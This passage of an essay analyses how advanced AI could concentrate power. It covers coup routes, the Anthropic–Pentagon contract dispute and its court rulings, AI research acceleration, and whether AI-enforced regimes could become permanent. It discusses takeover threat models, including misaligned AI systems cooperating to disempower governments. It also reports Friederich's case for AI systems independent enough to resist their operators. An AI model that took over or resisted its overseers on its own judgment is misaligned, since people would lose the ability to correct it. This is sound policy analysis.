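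The 23 percent also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If the chances of those were 80 and 70 percent, this risk would be about 13 percent overall (0.23 × 0.8 × 0.7). The estimate covers only control of the whole world's future, so a secure dictatorship in one country would not count. Forethought published both the essay, on 26 November, and *AI-Enabled Coups*, so their shared concern about heads of state is not independent confirmation. The reasons nonplus gives for the order of the routes are more useful than the percentages.

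Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked similar actors without giving numbers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI came next, then other autocracies that host large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. He wrote that companies have the data centres, models and expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

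Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported that Amodei wants democracies to outpace autocracies and supports export controls on chips for China. His central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

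Amodei has an interest in ranking China first, since export controls hold back his company's Chinese competitors. That ranking also makes more sense for some dangers than for others. China's government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove at home without dominating anyone abroad, and people in democracies have more to fear from their own governments' police than from China's. Amodei also lists actors one at a time, so his ranking does not separately include an elected leader and a company acting together, which nonplus considers one of the most likely routes to concentrated power.

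### Anthropic against the Department of War

Within a month of publishing the essay, Amodei was in open conflict with the US government. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

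Each side had a serious argument. A government that can automate surveillance and killing needs fewer people's consent, and Anthropic wanted to keep its product out of both. The department could reply that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the military does. It also worried about depending on a company that might change its mind. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with a contractor, Palantir, about how the operation had used Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

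The government told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company, when it could simply have ended the contract. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the narrower law on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she saw it as punishment for the company's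 public criticism of the administration's position in the contract talks. Her order blocks the wider campaign against Anthropic but leaves the department free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader 2018 law. It held by two votes to one that a company can create a supply chain risk without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but reasoned that it shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, whether or not it has a kill switch. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. They held that any error in not giving advance notice was harmless,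 because Hegseth later considered the company's objections and rejected them on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage, so she read it as covering deception and subversion, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

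On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force unless the court agrees.

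By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's, without waiting for the courts (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

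In this case the government was clearly the stronger party. Anthropic could refuse, sue and partly win, but it could not keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because the military could buy comparable models elsewhere. Close competition between developers makes it hard for any one of them to dominate the state, but it also means that one company's refusal does little to restrain a president. Several companies would have to refuse together, or the law would have to set the limits.

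Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. The appeals ruling matters most for future military systems. If a developer trained robots to reject certain orders, it would be restricting their function much as Anthropic restricted Claude's, and on the majority's reading the government could apparently exclude the developer for that. But the department's concern about dependence was also reasonable. If only one company could supply the armed forces, its training decisions would give it power over the state, however good its intentions.

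### What wealth has bought so far

The designation did not ruin Anthropic. The company went public on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed their first day at a price that valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 27* (2026) reports that the IPO raised nearly $94 billion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

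A company can't spend its market value, which mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn. It does have the $94 billion available, but that is roughly a tenth of annual US military spending. Going public also exposes a company to shareholder lawsuits and disclosure rules.

Wealth can also buy political influence. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025 from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and those that favoured safety rules did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and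 ballot measures.

The election result is weak evidence that voters can keep rich companies in check. The AI industry evidently didn't get the Congress it wanted despite its spending, but AI companies had funded both sides, and the Democrats won by wide margins for many other reasons. The policy analyst Emily DiVito told Critical Takes that even conservative Democrats will have to confront corporate power to some extent, because all of the party's winners promised to make life more affordable.

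AI companies might gain power without winning elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States where people still vote, mostly for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes. Election results would be weak evidence of this kind of power. It would be more useful to check whether Congress passed laws that most voters wanted and AI companies opposed.

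### How far ahead the leaders are

A company could threaten a state even with much less money if its AI were far better than anyone else's. The top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that an intelligence explosion could make even that gap decisive. The police and the army might then have no defence against the leading company's AI except that same AI.

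With such a lead, a company could attempt a coup by either of the company-led routes that Davidson and colleagues describe, selling the army AI systems loyal to the company or building weapons in private. Cotra notes that keeping several companies level would prevent this, but that a tighter race would leave each less time to make its systems safe.

In November 2026, the leading AI companies' models were still close in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. These rankings leave out the stronger models that developers have not released.

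AI research is speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At double speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. At ten times the old speed, it would represent two and a half years of progress. Even if rivals sped up just as much and stayed three months behind, the gap between their systems' abilities and the leader's would grow.

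Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but the redactions leave Congress and the public with little way to judge how fast one of the leading companies is moving. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Investors received some of the clearest warnings. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had reached the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

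A ratio of two to one is far short of an intelligence explosion, and a government that acts early doesn't need better AI than the company has. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Company leaders become the greater danger only if their company gains a lead so quickly or secretly that officials are no longer able to intervene, even though they still have the legal power to do so.

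The gap between countries is much wider, at least in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

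This makes it harder for an autocracy to overtake the democracies, which is the first possibility on Amodei's list and one of nonplus's two largest routes. Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, so China would probably have to steal leading models, obtain many more foreign chips or greatly expand its own chip production. Chinese AI does not lag in proportion to its hardware, since the best openly available models are Chinese and only some months behind the American leaders. During an intelligence explosion, however, a country's compute would limit how many AI systems it could run as researchers.

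Judging by the hardware figures, the American president is better placed than any other head of government to use AI to dominate the world, because companies under American law own most of the chips. Courts, Congress and elections restrain him far more than anything restrains China's leadership, which is the main reason to rank China as the greater danger. But by V-Dem's measure, these restraints weakened considerably in 2025. Amodei's ranking therefore depends on American checks and balances holding, and there is a reasonable case for reversing his first two places for the next few years.

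### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the most extreme of Hadshar's economic routes, one country or company outgrows everyone else, which would not require anyone to seize a government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more factories and robots, so a shortage of human workers no longer limits growth.

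How long one economy would take to outgrow the rest depends on the difference in growth rates. According to 80,000 Hours, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output. Suppose a country with a quarter grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. Its output compared with everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises each year by a factor of

1.30 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.26.

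After 14 years it would be 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the world total. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Starting share of world output | Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Years to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 14 |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 41 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 3% | 32 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 3% | 11 |

The second row shows how much the leader's timeline depends on secrecy. If other countries copied enough of the technology to grow by 20 percent a year, the leader would need 41 years instead of 14, and would have to stay ahead the whole time. No economy has grown by 30 percent a year for decades. China's long boom averaged about 10 percent, and it relied on foreign technology and trade, which a country trying to outgrow the world would have to restrict.

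In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) doubt that AI developers could keep the gains from AI. They write that new frontier models become commodities within months, and that technological revolutions rarely enrich the people who start them. Gutenberg, for example, went insolvent, and the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. They expect the lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce things AI needs to be useful. If they are right, AI companies are less likely to outgrow the rest of the world economy, but wealth could still concentrate among the owners of something else, such as chips or energy.

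Projecting fast revenue growth forward can be misleading. OpenAI took in almost three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). If its annual revenue of about $50 billion kept tripling every year, it would reach roughly $60 trillion, half of today's world output, in about six and a half years. But Fortune reported that this revenue had barely changed in the two months to the end of November.

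Other countries would also have time to react. They could stop selling the leader minerals and machinery, tax its exports, or steal its models. Several have nuclear weapons, and a country with 2 percent of world output and a few hundred warheads could still refuse to take orders. To dominate it, the leader would need military technology that could defeat those weapons, which wealth alone would not provide.

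A company would also have to deal with its own government. It would need land, power stations and permission to build at enormous scale, and would probably become the country's largest taxpayer long before it produced a tenth of world output. Officials could tax it more heavily, break it up or take it over, and Hegseth and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic for much less. If officials left the company alone, the reason would most likely be that they depended on it too much to act, or that some of them had decided to share in its power.

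## Whether an AI-backed regime could last indefinitely

Officials and company leaders who came to share power in this way might keep it for decades, but rulers have always lost it in the end. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) catalogued more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, and they write that "all political regimes eventually die." Some philosophers and economists think advanced technology could produce the first exception. If they are right, people who lost a democracy to AI could not expect to win it back the way Spaniards and Chileans did after their dictatorships.

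### Long-lived and irreversible regimes

A regime is entrenched, or locked in, when no remaining force can remove it. Its rulers may still be able to change it, but nobody can force them to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill treats rulers who could change course but never do as one of the central cases. He prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can.) Under that definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when the range of likely long-run outcomes shrinks sharply. A dictator's victory could shrink that range even if his policies later changed many times.

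A regime can last a long time without being irreversible. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year will last 100 years on average, but its chance of lasting a thousand is only about 1 in 23,000. Any constant risk, however small, will eventually bring a regime down. A regime is irreversible only if its yearly risk keeps shrinking, fast enough that the sum of all future risks is small.

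MacAskill describes how a regime might last indefinitely through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each period carried a 10 percent risk of collapse, the government would have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall at some point after that. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with each period, the government would have an 81 percent chance of never falling. Its founders would not need permanent control at the start, as long as they could use each period of security to make the next one longer and safer.

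### How dictatorships have ended

A regime can outlast its dictator, and when it does fall, another autocracy may replace it. In Iran, the shah and his regime fell in 1979, but clerics set up a new autocracy. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It reports that about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime and fewer than a quarter brought democracy.

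The autocrats most relevant to entrenchment are those who had ruled for at least 20 years. Among those whose rule ended after the Cold War, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to a revolt and 10 percent to a coup, according to *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022). The rest left in other ways, such as civil war or resignation. A year after the autocrat's rule ended, the same regime was still in power in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31 percent, and the country had become a democracy in 24 percent. When an autocrat had ruled for less than 20 years, democracy followed in 48 percent of cases.

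Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than a tenth in the decade to 2012. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. Democracy followed 45 percent of revolts but only 10 percent of successful coups. A government that used AI to prevent revolts would therefore close the most promising route back to democracy.

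Many dictators die in office, but their regimes usually survive. Of the 79 who died in office between 1946 and 2012, 87 percent left a regime that lasted at least through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) put the figure at about 80 percent for personalist dictatorships, in which one leader holds most of the power. Insiders usually want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor.

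Defeat by a foreign army, which ended Nazi Germany and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, has become rare since the Cold War. Economic failure mostly ends regimes indirectly, through the other causes. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low or growth was slow or negative, and that poverty was strongly linked to popular uprisings in particular.

Changes of belief are the hardest cause of regime change to count. Since 1789, regimes have most often ended through coups or changes that their own rulers guided. Some of those rulers were autocrats who had come to favour reform, and others were elected presidents who made themselves dictators.

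### What AI would have to prevent

| How rulers have lost power | How AI might prevent it | What that would require |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | He lives on, or AI enforces his goals after his death | Medicine that stops ageing, or a reliable way to give machines his goals |
| Insiders depose him | Loyal machines replace the generals and officials who could | Armed forces and ministries that run with almost no people |
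| The people revolt | AI finds organisers early, and robots break up crowds | Cheap monitoring of everyone and a large robotic police force |
| A foreign power defeats him | He conquers his rivals or becomes impossible to invade | Weapons that overcome nuclear deterrents, or defences that no weapon can overcome |
| The economy fails | AI and robots do the work | Automated industry that needs little foreign trade |
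| His successors stop believing | AI keeps to the founder's goals, or the state shapes what people want | Goals that stay fixed while the systems learn |

Governments already have much of the technology for monitoring everyone, though Chinese police who bought facial recognition reduced unrest without ending it. The other requirements are further away, and a regime would need nearly all of them. Suppose coups, revolts and foreign invasion each have a 1 percent chance of toppling a dictatorship in any given year. Eliminating coups and revolts would raise its expected life from about 33 years to 100, but an invasion would still topple it eventually.

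### Caplan's dilemma

The economist Bryan Caplan discussed permanent dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He noted that war destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China became much less totalitarian after their founding tyrants died. Stalin's regime survived him by nearly four decades, but Nikita Khrushchev denounced his terror and freed many of its prisoners. The 87 percent figure measures only whether the same group stayed in charge, so it doesn't reflect this kind of change.

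In a 2005 Econlib summary of his argument, Caplan wrote that totalitarian states last only if each generation of leaders believes in the system as firmly as the one before. But to keep up with freer countries, they have to expose future leaders to foreign ideas, and the comparison demoralises them. He concluded that the greatest dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any movement towards world government, because a world government would have no freer rivals to be compared with. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for leaders among the technologies that could make such a regime last.

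Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. He made these guesses long before today's AI. The 250-fold difference between the last two estimates shows how heavily his argument depends on rival states.

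AI could weaken the dilemma even while rivals exist. The Soviet Union needed scientists and diplomats who knew the West, and some of them came to prefer it. A government whose AI systems could read foreign research and design its weapons would have less need to let anyone travel abroad. But those systems would also have learned from foreign ideas, so the ruler would need a way to keep them loyal.

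### Machines that enforce a founder's goals

In 2021 the writer Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and described his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in "most important century"*, Cold Takes). *AGI and Lock-in* supplied much of the missing detail a year later.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that digital storage could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss. With enough investment, people could build AI-based institutions that faithfully pursued those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years or more.

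MacAskill explains how a dominant world power could last indefinitely. It would train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. All military and police robots would obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that didn't. The government would store copies of the original system in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload a copy to check that they had kept their goals, much as if Americans could ask James Madison what the Constitution meant.

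This argument holds only if the ruler can give machines goals that they can apply after his death, and those goals survive centuries of copying and learning. It also holds only if the machines do not take power for themselves and no rival is strong enough to interfere.

### Can a ruler's goals outlive him?

No written constitution can cover every case, so the machines would have to interpret it. An AI system that understood what the founder had meant might do this more consistently than human judges, who bring their own views. But developers can't yet be sure that a system will keep to a complicated goal in situations unlike those in its training. Solving this problem would help any ruler who wanted his wishes followed after his death.

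If the machines enforced a slightly distorted version of what the ruler wanted, that partial failure might not help his subjects, who would find the regime just as hard to remove.

A ruler could try to copy himself instead. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely unless outsiders interfered. But Stalin wanted personal power as well as the triumph of communism, and each copy would want that power for itself. A regime full of suspicious rivals might be less stable than the real Politburo. The plan would work better if the ruler were a fanatic who cared only about a cause, or if the copies, unlike him, were content to obey.

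### Do copied systems drift?

Accidental damage would be a minor problem. Suppose a government keeps ten copies of a system, each with a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces any that it loses. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in 100 billion billion. Ordinary error-correction methods can also repair small faults by comparing copies.

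Copies of an AI system do not protect it from anything that affects all of them at once, such as a hidden flaw in the original, sabotage by its maintainers, or a devastating war. If the yearly risk of such a failure were only 0.1 percent, the system would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Learning is a greater danger to the regime's goals than copying. An AI would have to keep learning to understand the world it governed, and it might then come to interpret its goals differently. The regime could reload the original AI to check later systems, but an AI built in 2040 would struggle to judge weapons and institutions from 2140, and might have to rely on those systems' own explanations. MacAskill expects this difficulty to fade as society approaches "technological maturity", when it has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Until then, the regime would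 have to keep its goals fixed through the fastest technological change in history.

### Who would hold power over the machines?

A ruler who depended entirely on AI would have nobody left to protect him from it. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency as one way for power to become entrenched, because people cannot remove systems they need to survive. The same would be true of the ruler, and if his systems turned out to be misaligned, his rule could end in an AI takeover.

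The possibility that AI systems would abandon a dictator makes permanent human rule less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk that people lose power permanently. The Soviet officers who abandoned the coup plotters in 1991 helped an elected president survive, but AI systems that did the same to a dictator would have no particular reason to hold an election.

Machines that faithfully enforced a constitution could also bind the ruler who wrote it. If he changed his mind at 80, they might treat his new orders as a violation. He could reserve a right to amend the constitution, but the easier it was for him to amend, the easier it would be for someone else to change it by deceiving or coercing him. His successors might also inherit the right.

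### Would rivals remain?

A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion could well put one country or alliance in this position.

Rivals might also survive but be unable to overthrow the regime. If defence became much easier than attack, each state could hold its territory forever, and a dictatorship could be safe without conquering the others. MacAskill thinks this could eventually apply to whole star systems, so whoever settled them first might keep them permanently. On Earth, however, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them.

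North Korea is good evidence that a poor, isolated regime can resist outside pressure for a long time, but not that one can be irreversible. The same family has ruled since 1948, through two successions, despite a far richer democracy across the border. The country's army, nuclear weapons and Chinese support deter invasion, and strict control of information limits the comparisons with other countries that Caplan thought so damaging to such regimes. But its rulers have always depended on trade and human officials, and they still have to worry about both.

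While several powers have comparable AI, none can rely on the others to fall behind, and each can help the others' dissidents. The most dangerous period would probably begin when one power gained a lead large enough to stop the rest from catching up. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that cannot be tested against any historical record.

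### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

Dictators use violence partly because they fear losing power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that long-serving rulers became more repressive towards the end of their time in office, when they had few other tools left, and that repression tended to ease in the five years after they were gone. If fear drives repression, a ruler whom nobody could remove might have little reason to imprison anyone. MacAskill points out that a regime wouldn't even need surveillance if it knew its citizens would never rebel.

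In the same data, however, repression rose most under the rulers who went on to die in office, so for them violence and security went together. This does not refute the argument, because they may have kept power only by using violence, which a ruler with perfect security would not need. But no dictator has ever had perfect security, so nobody can observe how such a ruler would behave.

Security also removes a reason to treat people well, if Eibl and Hertog are right that Oman's government built clinics and schools because it feared revolt. A secure ruler would have less reason either to hurt his subjects or to help them, so how he treated them would depend mainly on his character.

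A ruler's character is a poor safeguard. Like Hadshar, MacAskill thinks people who seize power are more likely than others to have dangerous traits, such as sadism. Some rulers have also killed for reasons other than survival. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people in the name of religious unity. A ruler with a similar belief and no fear of revolt could take as long as he liked to act on it. Even a well-meaning dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument and would face no pressure to notice his mistakes.

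A dictatorship could use AI to secure its rule peacefully. MacAskill suggests that a post-AGI dictatorship would probably be popular, because the state could design the minds of its subjects, whether artificial or biological, to support it. Surveys would show contentment, and prisons might be empty. But people's approval would be no evidence that the ruler governed well, because he would have removed their ability to object.

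### Locking in democracy

Someone worried about a permanent dictatorship might want to make democracy permanent first. MacAskill notes that people with power often want to lock in their own values, because leaving the future open could let a fascist regime take over. He also warns that locking in today's moral norms could end moral progress, which may depend on new generations seeing things differently.

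The American Constitution shows what could go wrong if machines enforced a country's founding rules. Madison owned slaves, and the document he helped to write protected slavery. In 1789 most states barred women and most black Americans from voting. If machines had enforced the founders' understanding from then on, the amendment process would still have allowed reform in principle. But the country abolished slavery only after a civil war, and the states counted as ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment included Southern governments set up after the Union's victory. Machines that applied the rules strictly might have rejected those ratifications.

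Democracy still differs from other things that people might lock in, because its central rules are procedures for changing the others. A permanent guarantee of free elections would leave voters free to change taxes, borders, marriage and almost everything else, whereas a permanent religious code would fix many of those matters. In the terms of *AGI and Lock-in*, guaranteeing elections would rule out a much smaller share of possible futures.

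Germany's 1949 constitution has a modest version of such a guarantee. It forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves the details of elections to ordinary law. Human judges enforce this ban, so later generations can still reinterpret its terms.

An AI system that enforced a similar rule forever would need an exact definition of a free election and of who may vote in one. Countries still disagree about whether prisoners, foreign residents and 16-year-olds should vote, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to have to decide what rights digital beings should have. A mistake about any of these groups could permanently deny the vote to most of the people the government ruled. It would be safer to entrench only a ban on seizing power, and to make the ban lapse unless a large majority renewed it every few decades. Renewals would let people correct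 mistakes in the ban, although they would also give a would-be dictator a chance to end it.

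## The argument for putting democracy first, premise by premise

Even a modest constitutional ban on seizing power would need a legislature to adopt it, courts to apply it and a press to report breaches. If those institutions were already weak when advanced AI arrived, it might be too late to add such protections. Some people therefore argue that protecting democratic institutions should take priority over other AI safety measures. The case for this is much stronger under some meanings of "priority" than others.

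### Three forms of the claim

The weak form of the democracy-first claim makes protecting democracy one of several top priorities in AI safety, alongside alignment. The constraint form rules out any safety measure that would put power beyond democratic correction. Under the strict form, other safety work has to wait until democratic institutions are secure.

Suppose a legislature is considering a new agency that could shut down any data centre within an hour. Someone who held the weak form would weigh the gain in safety against the danger of abuse. Someone who held the constraint form would accept the agency only if courts could review its orders and the legislature could abolish it. Someone who held the strict form would repair the courts and the legislature before setting up the agency.

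The weak form has the most supporters. 80,000 Hours counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but gives its top rating to AI takeover. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) wants democratic leaders to include the safety of democratic systems in the discussion of AI safety. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes alignment and strong institutions as complements that cannot replace each other.

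The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, co-wrote that draft. His earlier paper, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), had already treated the two concerns together. It discussed the threat to democracy from "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not a human intended the harm. To counter them, he wanted an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI. He had also signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

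Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, come closest to the constraint form. They argue that AGI could be aligned and still be unsafe for democracy, and that institutions run by people must be able, and expected, to exercise meaningful control over it. They consider public comment insufficient, because a company that asks for comments still chooses the questions. They also want citizens to decide whether anyone should build AGI at all.

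None of these writers holds the strict form. Michael Dickens argued in two 2026 essays that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, but he doesn't hold it either, because he would put an international halt to frontier AI development first. In online debates within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, some people have suggested that protecting American democracy may be the most important issue of all. They did not propose postponing alignment research until democracy was safe.

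The three forms also need different support. A person can accept the constraint form and still think that alignment deserves most of the money, because a rule about what safety measures may not do is easy to follow in most research. The weak form also requires that work on democracy can achieve something. The strict form requires that this work be better than every alternative, including alignment research that could go on at the same time.

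### Who controls an aligned AI?

The argument starts from the premise that solving alignment would not settle who controls AI. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in detail in 2023 that the operators of an aligned system far more capable than any person could use it as a weapon or to build a stable totalitarian state. They might also give it so much freedom to defend their rule that they eventually lost control of it.

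Friederich borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between risks that come from a transition and risks that come from a lasting state of affairs. The danger from misaligned AI would fall to nearly zero once developers knew how to align their systems and did so. But aligned AI would remain dangerous for as long as it existed, because new operators would keep taking over and existing ones could change their minds. If the chance that someone used aligned AI to take permanent control were 1 percent a year, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be about 40 percent.

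Dickens imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The AI could defeat the army if the president sent it, and the programme's head could ignore any law Congress passed. Democracy would then survive only if he allowed it to, even though a democracy had built the system. Cotra likewise calls a world that depends on AI for its defence extremely precarious, even without misalignment.

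Dickens sees two ways to avoid a concentration of power. AI might advance slowly and spread widely, or developers might train a superintelligence to protect people's liberties and refuse orders that violate them. For the first, he sketches a plan in which developers share each new system while it is only a little better than the last, so that a leader who withheld one could not win a conflict with everyone else. He gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of working. He would prefer to halt AI development, which would need much the same treaties and monitoring.

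Readers of Dickens's essay objected that officials would take over the project he describes long before its head could use it against them, and that Robert Oppenheimer did not seize power when his laboratory built the atomic bomb. But Oppenheimer would have needed aircrews to drop the bomb and soldiers to hold the capital, and any of them could have refused. The objection about officials is stronger, because Dickens's scenario, like a coup by a company leader, depends on the project gaining its lead too quickly or too secretly for officials to intervene.

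A more basic objection to putting democracy first is that if misaligned AI systems took power for themselves, democracy would end no matter how well people had protected their courts and elections. Cotra points out that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments, despite having different goals.

This objection to the strict form is close to decisive, since no institution would be secure while it relied on misaligned AI. But it does not refute the premise, because alignment can be necessary for democracy without being sufficient. Friederich adds that companies already have a strong interest in making AI do what they intend, but much less interest in limiting what they themselves could do with it.

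### Symbiosis instead of obedience

Friederich concludes that liberal democracies should aim for "symbiosis" with AI systems rather than for AI that obeys its operators. These systems would serve human welfare and respect human rights, but be independent enough to resist anyone who tries to take them over. People would maintain them across generations, as they do universities, energy systems and constitutional courts. He compares the AI systems to academia in particular, because its norms make it hard for a powerful person to bend research to his own purposes.

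Friederich proposes that democracies develop such systems, preferably before autocracies develop their own, while avoiding catastrophic misalignment. If the systems made the democracies' economies grow quickly, other countries would want to join them, and the democracies could require those countries to adopt democratic norms and human rights first. He admits that every step would be extremely hard.

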